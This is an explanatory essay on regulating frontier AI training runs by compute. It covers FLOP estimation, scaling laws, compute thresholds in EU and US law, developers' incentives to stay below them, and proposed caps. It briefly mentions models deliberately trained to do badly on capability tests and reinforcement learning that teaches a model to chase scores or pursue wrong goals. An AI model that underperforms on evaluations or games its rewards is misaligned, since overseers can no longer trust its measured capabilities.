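# Regulating frontier AI training runs by compute when their risks are uncertain

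## Training runs, compute and the two uncertain links to risk

Compute-based regulation of AI imposes legal duties, limits or payments based on the amount of calculation used to make a model. It targets frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Governments fear that such models could help people carry out large-scale attacks, or could act against their makers' intentions. The United States issued a rule of this kind in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. Harm depends on what a model can do and on what happens once people use it, and the amount of calculation is only a rough guide to either.

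### What a training run is and how to count it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run computes those numbers from data. For a language model, the data are mostly text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, the training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes two stages that are now standard. Pretraining is the very large stage of next-token prediction described above. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Some rules count only the compute used in pretraining, and others count the compute used in both stages.

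Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with fractional parts. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

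Nobody has to count operations one at a time. For the standard type of language model, a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. Processing one token takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, which adds another 4. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but for large models this is usually a small share of the total.

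Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Llama Team report 3.8 × 10^25. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the same formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14 × 10^23. The close match is probably weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, since researchers often use the formula to produce the published figure. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting only the parameters active for each token.

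### What more compute buys

Developers pay for runs of this size because extra compute very predictably lowers a model's loss, which is its average error when predicting text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws. A common form is L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α, where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that extra compute cannot lower, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Different experimental settings give different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical fit, not a theorem.

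Particular abilities are harder to forecast than loss, partly because of how people score them. Suppose a model earns credit for a ten-step problem only if it gets every step right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 11 percent of such problems, and one that reaches 95 percent per step solves about 60 percent. A modest, smooth improvement in accuracy per step therefore looks like a leap in the score. Heim and Koessler add that on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while.

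Forecasts of abilities can still succeed. Before training its largest model, the Llama Team used small runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, together with older Llama 2 models, to predict that model's score on a set of science questions called ARC Challenge. The forecast extrapolated across more than three orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. New abilities are harder to predict than scores on an existing test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would arrive at which loss. On the company's own test data, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and at about 0.76 a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

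### The two uncertain links

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of the correlations is perfect, and the two conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. For a regulator, the chain reduces to two links: the *capability link* from compute to what a model can do, and the *harm link* from what a model can do to the damage that follows.

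OpenAI's o3 is a case where the capability link slips. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison of pretraining loss with a general capability score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not register the effects of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. A Chinese news report on the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

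| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much bigger pretrained model, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. A regulator who ranked these models by the strength of their pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a rule that counted every stage might rank the models somewhat better, but it would still miss gains from better methods. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP,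 including some that advanced the frontier.

The harm link is uncertain for different reasons. A model that can break widely used encryption could do enormous damage in the wrong hands while banks, hospitals and governments still rely on the vulnerable schemes, but it is far less dangerous once they have moved to stronger ones. In late 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity. The danger also depends on the developer's safeguards. A company that screens requests and vets its users creates less danger than one that publishes the same model for anyone to download and alter. Heim and Koessler list the general factors: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders,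 how many malicious actors there are and how capable they are, and how well society copes with attacks and failures.

Testing helps much more with the link between compute and capability than with the link between capability and harm. Once a model exists, evaluators can measure many of its abilities directly, and the compute figure matters less. They cannot settle how much harm the model will cause by testing it, because that depends on people outside the laboratory and can change after release even if the model does not.

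The two uncertainties also multiply. Marginal harm, the extra expected damage from one more unit of compute, equals the capability gained from that unit times the harm per unit of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that officials' highest plausible estimate of the capability gain is three times their lowest, and that their highest plausible estimate of the harm per unit of capability is ten times their lowest. Their highest plausible estimate of marginal harm is then thirty times their lowest, which leaves a wide range from which to choose a limit or a price.

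### Why regulators look at training at all

The main argument for starting with training, despite these loose links, is that regulators can act earlier than if they regulated what models can do or how people use them. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and so can estimate the compute before the run begins. Heim and Koessler note that developers have strong commercial reasons to get this estimate right. They also point out that some precautions must be in place during the run, above all security against theft of the model.

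Large runs are also expensive and hard to hide. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, at roughly 400 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, the run would take about 67 days without interruptions. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) identify four properties of computing hardware that data and algorithms lack. Outsiders can detect large clusters, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can measure the quantities, and a few companies control key steps in chipmaking. They also acknowledge that small, specialised models with dangerous abilities could escape any compute-based rule.

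The number of firms is also small. The research organisation Epoch AI counts five best-resourced frontier developers, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. A modest agency could therefore manage a regime for frontier training. Other firms may also be able to attempt a large run, since Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute.

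### Five designs applied to one run

A hypothetical developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, with 800 billion parameters and about 20.8 trillion tokens. These proportions are realistic, since *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) pairs a model of 1 trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens, for 1.59 × 10^26 FLOP. On Meta's cluster the run would take about six months. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, but they describe the rental price they assume, $1.80 per chip-hour, as rather optimistic. At that price and the speed Meta achieved, the run would cost $125 million. The example uses a round figure of $100 million. The rules in the table are invented, and only the size of the run stays fixed.

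| Design | Example of a rule | What happens to the 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Duties apply above 10^25 FLOP | The run is lawful. The developer must notify the government, test the model and guard it against theft. |
| Compute cap on one run | No run may exceed 5 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer must halve the run or drop it. |
| Compute cap on a company | No company may use more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year for research | The run is lawful but takes a third of the year's allowance. |
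| Per-run charge, flat | $5 million for any run above 10^25 FLOP | The developer pays $5 million, and would pay the same for a run twice the size. |
| Per-run charge, rising | $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP | The developer pays $10 million, or saves money by training with less. |
| Per-run penalty | A fine of 20 percent of the run's cost for failing to report it | The developer pays nothing if it reports the run and $20 million if the government catches it hiding one. |
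| Hybrid design | A cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the government lifts if the developer's previous model passes a safety test | The run goes ahead at full size only after a pass. |

Thresholds and caps are easy to confuse because both are numbers of FLOP set by a rule. A developer that exceeds a threshold may keep training but has to meet certain duties, whereas one that reaches a cap must stop. Laws so far have mostly used thresholds, at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

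A charge and a penalty both cost money, but a developer that pays a charge has done nothing wrong. That difference may not affect the decisions of a company that considers only money. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the $20 million fine in the table has an expected cost of $10 million, the same as the rising charge.

Caps and charges also leave the government uncertain about different things. If it caps compute, it knows the most that a law-abiding company will use, but not how much useful work the company will give up. If it charges for compute, it knows the price of each extra unit, but not how much companies will buy. Both policies act only on compute, so their effect on harm still depends on both links.

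Companies will react to any of these rules. Some may accept a rule by supporting it, signing up to it or complying without being forced. Acceptance helps a government a great deal, because developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. It can also be a warning sign, if a company likes a rule mainly because it burdens smaller rivals. Others may fight a rule in the legislature or the courts, or avoid it, for instance by stopping the imaginary run just below the threshold or moving effort into a stage of training that the rule does not count. Kaplan raised a version of this problem in the December article, noting that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

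A good design would prevent the most expected harm for each useful model it delays or blocks. The problem is to find the design that comes closest when both links are uncertain and the companies it regulates can support, resist or get around it.

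## Compute thresholds that trigger scrutiny

A compute threshold picks out only a small group of models for the government and the developer to examine. It does not prevent anyone from training a model, and its defenders justify it by this limited role.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure of risk is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the requirements it triggers should be. Because training compute is a crude measure, they propose using it to alert governments to upcoming models that could be dangerous and to ensure that developers put enough resources into finding out what those models can do. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions, such as security against theft, to apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can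 drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

If regulators measured dangerous capabilities directly instead of using compute, someone would have to test every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and that only the largest companies could afford them. Capability tests also come late, and a developer can game them by training a model to do badly on them. The number of users, another possible trigger, is unknown until after a model's release. A third, "effective compute", adjusts the raw figure for better training methods, but it depends on a choice of benchmark that experts have not agreed on.

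*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article by Pistillo and colleagues, adds another reason to scrutinize the largest runs, which is that abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Part of that jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as the previous section explained, but Pistillo and colleagues reply that an exactly right answer is often what matters in practice. If surprises are most likely in runs larger than any yet tested, a regulator with few staff should examine those runs first.

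Other fields also use size thresholds to decide which firms get extra scrutiny, even though crossing one doesn't prove that a firm is dangerous. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and US law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to extra scrutiny.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why a compute threshold that triggers scrutiny should not also decide what may go ahead. Safety regulators in other industries often limit the risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Such a limit can settle whether an activity proceeds because it describes the harm people want to avoid, which a FLOP count does not. Koessler and colleagues therefore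 use compute to choose which models to examine, and capability tests to trigger further safeguards or a pause. In principle, they would prefer to decide what proceeds using direct estimates of risk, but they consider today's estimates too unreliable for that.

Koessler co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A group of experts convened at the request of California's governor reached a similar but less favorable view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against using training compute alone and conclude that, if governments use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial screen. They add that because risk varies continuously, any single threshold will misclassify some models on either side.

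### Choosing the threshold

The filter can miss a dangerous model or send a harmless one for review. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed dangerous models but more needless reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year and 10 are dangerous.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 4 | 6 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 4 | 26 |
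| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 | 59 |
| Below 10^24 | 1 | 99 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches four dangerous models and triggers six needless reviews. Lowering it to 10^25 catches four more dangerous models but adds 26 needless reviews. Lowering it further to 10^24 catches only one more dangerous model and adds another 59 needless reviews.

The best threshold depends on the relative costs of two errors, reviewing a model needlessly and missing a model that should have been reviewed. We assume a needless review costs $1 million, including the developer's and regulator's time. The cost of a missed model is the harm a review would have prevented, averaged over all missed models, including those that cause no harm. The table below gives the total cost of both errors in millions of dollars.

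| Cost of a missed model | Threshold 10^26 | Threshold 10^25 | Threshold 10^24 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | **36** | 42 | 96 | 190 |
| $20 million | 126 | **72** | 111 | 190 |
| $80 million | 486 | 192 | **171** | 190 |
| $500 million | 3,006 | 1,032 | 591 | **190** |

The rule behind the table is that the regulator should extend the filter to a further band of models when the dangerous share of that band is above *r* / (*m* + *r*), where *m* is the cost of missing a dangerous model and *r* is the cost of a needless review. With *m* at $20 million and *r* at $1 million, the cut-off is about 4.8 percent. The filter should therefore cover the band from 10^25 to 10^26, where 13 percent of models are dangerous, but not the band below it, where 1.7 percent are.

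Anyone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe will put *m* very high, and the bottom row then favors reviewing everything only if every review is equally good. The EU's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. A unit of that size could spend almost a full year of one person's work on each of the 40 models above 10^25 in the example, but only about nine weeks on each if it reviewed all 200. If thorough reviews find 90 percent of dangerous models and hurried ones find half, the regulator catches about seven dangerous models with the threshold at 10^25 and only five by reviewing everything.

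The same rule supports the view that compute should not decide what is permitted. Suppose crossing the threshold triggered a ban instead of a review, and blocking a harmless model cost $100 million. If *m*, the harm from a missed dangerous model, were still $20 million, a ban would make sense only for a band in which more than 83 percent of models were dangerous. The top band in the example reaches only 40 percent. Compute is a crude measure that can justify a $1 million review, but it could justify a $100 million ban only if the harm from a missed model were much larger.

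Heim and Koessler group thresholds by whether they are above, at or below the frontier, which they placed between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A threshold above the frontier covers only models with unprecedented abilities and risks missing dangerous models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier lets governments check what companies report about current models. One below it gives a margin of safety but leads to many needless reviews. Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pretraining, and Pistillo and colleagues compare this improvement to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A regulator might therefore leave a buffer by setting the threshold lower than current abilities suggest.

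### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower than the American measures do.

| | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
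| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report planned training, security measures and the results of adversarial tests | None in the order itself |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
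| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, applies from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The previous section's hypothetical run, at exactly 10^26 FLOP, would fall under the AI Act but not under any of the three American measures, which cover only runs above that figure.

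Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the number of users, the size of the dataset and the results of evaluations. The threshold is therefore a default that either side can overturn with better evidence, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

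The Commission can also change the threshold, and in 2026 it considered doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early that year put a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026.

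Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report any tests and security measures they had carried out on their models. It did not directly require them to test or secure the models, but it put pressure on them to have something to report. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the order was aimed at future models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

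California and New York kept the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added a test of company size. Under California's SB 53, any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The vetoed bill SB 1047 combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost above $100 million. It would also have tied fines to the cost of a model's compute.

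A revenue test protects small companies, but it can exempt the wrong ones. Three months before California's governor signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic tests of company size because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no product to sell could train one of the world's largest models and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties. A test based on revenue alone would also cover big firms that do little AI work. Requiring both high compute and high revenue excludes those firms, but it also misses every model that fails either condition.

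The fines differ far more than the thresholds. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's fine is small compared with the cost of a large training run, so SB 53 depends much more on publicity and on companies wanting to be seen obeying the law.

### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

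A compute threshold is only useful as a filter if most models fall below it. Pistillo and colleagues note that two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and that more than 200 had by the time they wrote. Today's thresholds could also come to capture many more models.

One 2025 forecast uses Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to project how each year's new releases up to 2028 will be distributed by training compute, under several scenarios, and then counts the models above each threshold. It predicts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 percent intervals). It also predicts that each year will add more models than the year before. In a separate projection, Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

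A simplified calculation shows why more models cross a fixed threshold each year. Suppose developers release 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and another 15 in each factor of ten below that. Suppose also that the largest run grows fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler cite. If the largest run is ten times the threshold today, 15 new models cross it this year. As the gap between the threshold and the largest run widens, 24 cross next year, then 33 and 42 in the two years after that. The four-year total is 114, even though the number of models released near the frontier each year stays the same.

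A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of newly covered models roughly steady. If the rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date, the 2025 forecast's median is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload that a small agency could plan for.

These forecasts are uncertain, partly because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI therefore looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, and estimates how much compute they used. The count may be too high if a developer reached that score through better methods and less compute. Growth in training compute may also slow, as Anthropic's relatively small runs of 2026 suggest.

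A more serious weakness of a moving threshold is that a model that could help someone build a weapon might fall below it when another company trains a bigger model, even though the first model is no safer than before. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because their duties would depend on how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret.

Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability, is a reason to lower the threshold instead. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a regulator who wanted to keep catching models with that capability would have to lower the threshold accordingly. After three years, a threshold that tracks a fixed capability would be 16 times lower than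 today's, while one that follows a frontier growing fourfold a year would be 64 times higher. A regulator could describe either as an update for technical progress, even though the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

Heim and Koessler consider this a dilemma, because a lower threshold also brings in startups and universities that can now afford such runs. They also think the AI Act gives the Commission incomplete guidance. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but it does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. The Act also leaves out two considerations that matter more: what regulators have learned about which models are dangerous, and how well society has adapted to them.

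A single compute threshold cannot serve for long both to discover new dangers and to monitor known ones, because the first aim requires raising it and the second requires lowering it. A threshold meant to discover new dangers should rise with the frontier. Transformer recommends testing the newest generation of models and, if nothing dangerous turns up, raising the threshold for the next. A threshold meant to monitor a danger that evaluators have already found should fall as that capability takes less compute to reach, until either society has adapted or so many developers can reach it that reviewing them all is hopeless.

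### The jump in duties and the incentive to stay below it

One more operation can move a developer from no special duties to the full set. Economists call a sudden jump in cost like this a notch, and they expect firms to gather just below it, which is called bunching. In France, for example, many labour law duties begin at 50 employees, and noticeably more firms have 49 employees than 50.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a developer that cuts its compute to avoid scrutiny also gets a weaker and presumably less dangerous model. This is a good answer for large cuts but a poor one for small cuts. A developer chooses the size of its run to maximize profit, and a run slightly smaller than the most profitable size loses very little. Suppose that shrinking a run of about 10^26 FLOP reduces profit by $100 million × (ln *x*)², where *x* is the planned compute divided by the compute actually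 used. This formula is invented, but any smooth profit curve behaves in much the same way near its peak. A developer that had planned a run 10 percent above the threshold loses $0.9 million by cutting it to the threshold, so it makes the cut if the duties would cost $5 million. At that cost, the developer breaks even on a run planned at 25 percent above the threshold, so every run planned between 1 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP ends up at 10^26 or just under.

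With the exponent of 0.05 from the previous section, cutting compute from 1.25 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP raises the loss by about 1 percent. The resulting model is almost as capable as the one the developer first planned, but it no longer triggers scrutiny.

Developers shrink a wider range of planned runs to stay under the threshold when the duties cost more relative to the run. If the duties cost $20 million instead of $5 million, developers shrink every run planned at up to 56 percent above the threshold. At a threshold of 10^25, runs cost about a tenth as much. If the possible loss of profit falls in proportion and the duties still cost $5 million, developers shrink runs planned at up to twice the threshold. A low threshold with heavy duties therefore distorts decisions the most, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds.

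The leading companies are unlikely to keep their training runs just under the threshold if the runs they plan are many times larger. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that companies' internal operations already produce most of the information a transparency rule would require, so complying adds little cost. Bunching is a greater concern among second-tier developers whose best plan falls near the threshold. Even there, outsiders would have trouble detecting it because so many compute figures are secret or estimated.

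Developers can also avoid a threshold without giving up capability by shifting compute outside a model's initial training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute each time the finished model answers. The AI Act and SB 53 close part of this gap by counting later stages of training as well as pretraining, but neither counts the compute a model uses when it answers. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models at the training stage, but not sufficient as rules for what happens afterwards.

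Another weakness is that companies usually count their own compute. Bommasani and colleagues describe widespread "null compliance" with an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide whether they were covered, and firms treated the rule as not applying to them. Transformer considers concealment of a frontier run very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for a run at ten times the threshold, but a company at 1.05 times the threshold has much more room to choose a counting method that puts the run below it.

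Legislators can make the jump smaller by setting several thresholds with gradually increasing duties, although each would have its own small group of runs just below it. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor compute below the main threshold so that regulators can spot a developer splitting one run into several. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP weakens the incentive to trim a run more directly, because the developer cannot be sure the smaller run will go unregulated. California's SB 53 gives regulators no such power. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Until it does, a developer that stays just under 10^26 FLOP can be sure the law won't apply to it.

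## Hard limits on training and research compute

A compute cap forbids runs that would only be reviewed under a threshold, so it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. In the previous section's invented example, where blocking a harmless model cost $100 million, a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP breaks even if the average dangerous model would do $150 million of harm. For runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the break-even figure is $650 million. People who favor caps expect far more harm than that, because they are thinking of attacks that kill large numbers of people or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

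### The case for a cap

High stakes alone do not justify a compute cap, because a review that reliably caught dangerous models would prevent the same harm with less restriction. The case for a cap is strongest where reviews are likely to fail. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to limit compute instead. A review of the finished model may also come too late, because a developer can use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has seen it, and nobody can recall stolen parameters.

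Competition strengthens the case for a cap, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and a cap on all of them prevents this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) makes this argument for a worldwide moratorium, with provisions borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The argument is weaker for a national cap, which leaves foreign rivals free to continue.

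### What a cap can limit

A cap on the compute used in a single run is the simplest to write, but it doesn't limit the rest of a company's research. A company able to perform 10^27 FLOP a year could obey a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run and still carry out a hundred runs at the limit, using them to find better methods. As methods improve, a cap fixed in FLOP allows more capable models. If the compute needed keeps halving every nine months, as in the estimates cited earlier, a run at the cap will achieve as much in one year as a run with 2.5 times the compute would today, and in two years as much as a run with 6.3 times the compute.

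A cap on a company's yearly research compute covers experiments too, so it slows the search for better methods. It does not stop the company from using its whole allowance on one very large run. Auditors would also have to distinguish research from serving customers when both use the same chips.

Some proposals limit research to a share of a company's compute, but the amount of research this allows grows with the company's total compute. Suppose a company uses half its compute for research to make models more capable, and a new rule cuts that share to 5 percent. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, the 5 percent share will equal the original amount of research compute in about 20 months.

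A scheduled cap rises by amounts announced in advance. If the cap doubles each year and methods improve at the rate above, the best legal model improves as if compute were growing fivefold a year. If frontier compute quadruples each year, with the same progress in methods, the frontier improves as if compute were growing tenfold a year.

### Proposed limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify limits. The lowest limit is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The highest are in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

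| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Lighter control above (FLOP) | Other hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, monitoring | 10^23 FLOP for post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licensing | Computing speed of 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licensing | Computing speed of 10^20 FLOP per second |

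The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling but, in the same sentence, describe it as a trigger for more scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote that paper and another with Barten, which classifies the figure as a prohibition.

Much of the thousandfold range comes from disagreement over whether to allow training beyond the present frontier. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development close to its 2025 level, so they set their cap slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art that year. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. The proposed treaty cannot recall those models, so it also limits their further training. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, allow runs at that scale and well above it.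 Both proposals require a license from 10^25 FLOP and forbid only runs a hundred times larger.

Better methods also take longer to offset a low cap. If they halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, it would take about seven and a half years for a run of 10^24 FLOP to become as productive as a run of 10^27 is today. The draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms to slow this process.

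However, a low cap is much harder to enforce. At the speed Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1, 1,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 of them for more than nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 such chips if nobody is trying to hide it, but that one with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building. A high cap, on the other hand, may not restrict anyone for some time. For example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

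### Why a limit can protect better than a tax

Developers know more about their models than governments do, and a government may not know what developers are able to find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask which rule gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator is this poorly informed. In their economic model, a firm develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The level of development can represent the FLOP used in training. More development is better if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful, and development can't be undone. As the firm develops the technology, it gathers private information about which it is and decides when to stop. The firm also accepts more risk than the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

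The regulator sets a payment for each level of development at which the firm might stop. It judges each set of payments by the worst result that any pattern of learning could produce. A hard quota gives the best worst-case result. The firm pays nothing extra for further development until it reaches the quota, where it must stop. The 2024 version of the paper adds a flat entry fee because it counts tax revenue as a benefit to the regulator. A November 2025 revision leaves revenue out and drops the fee.

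The following example, adapted from one of theirs, uses invented numbers. The firm and the regulator both start out 60 percent confident that a technology is safe. If it is safe, each unit of development earns $1 billion. If it is harmful, each unit costs the firm $1 billion, and society's total loss is the firm's loss plus $0.1 billion times the square of the number of units. The firm can develop up to 20 units. If the regulator relied only on its initial 60 percent confidence, it would stop development at 2.5 units. The table gives society's expected gain or loss in billions of dollars, and treats the tax as a transfer that does not affect the total.

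| What the firm learns before it starts | No rule | Tax of $0.3 billion per unit | Cap of 2.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −12 | 0 | +0.25 |
| A little | −6 | −6 | +0.56 |
| Everything | +12 | +12 | +1.5 |

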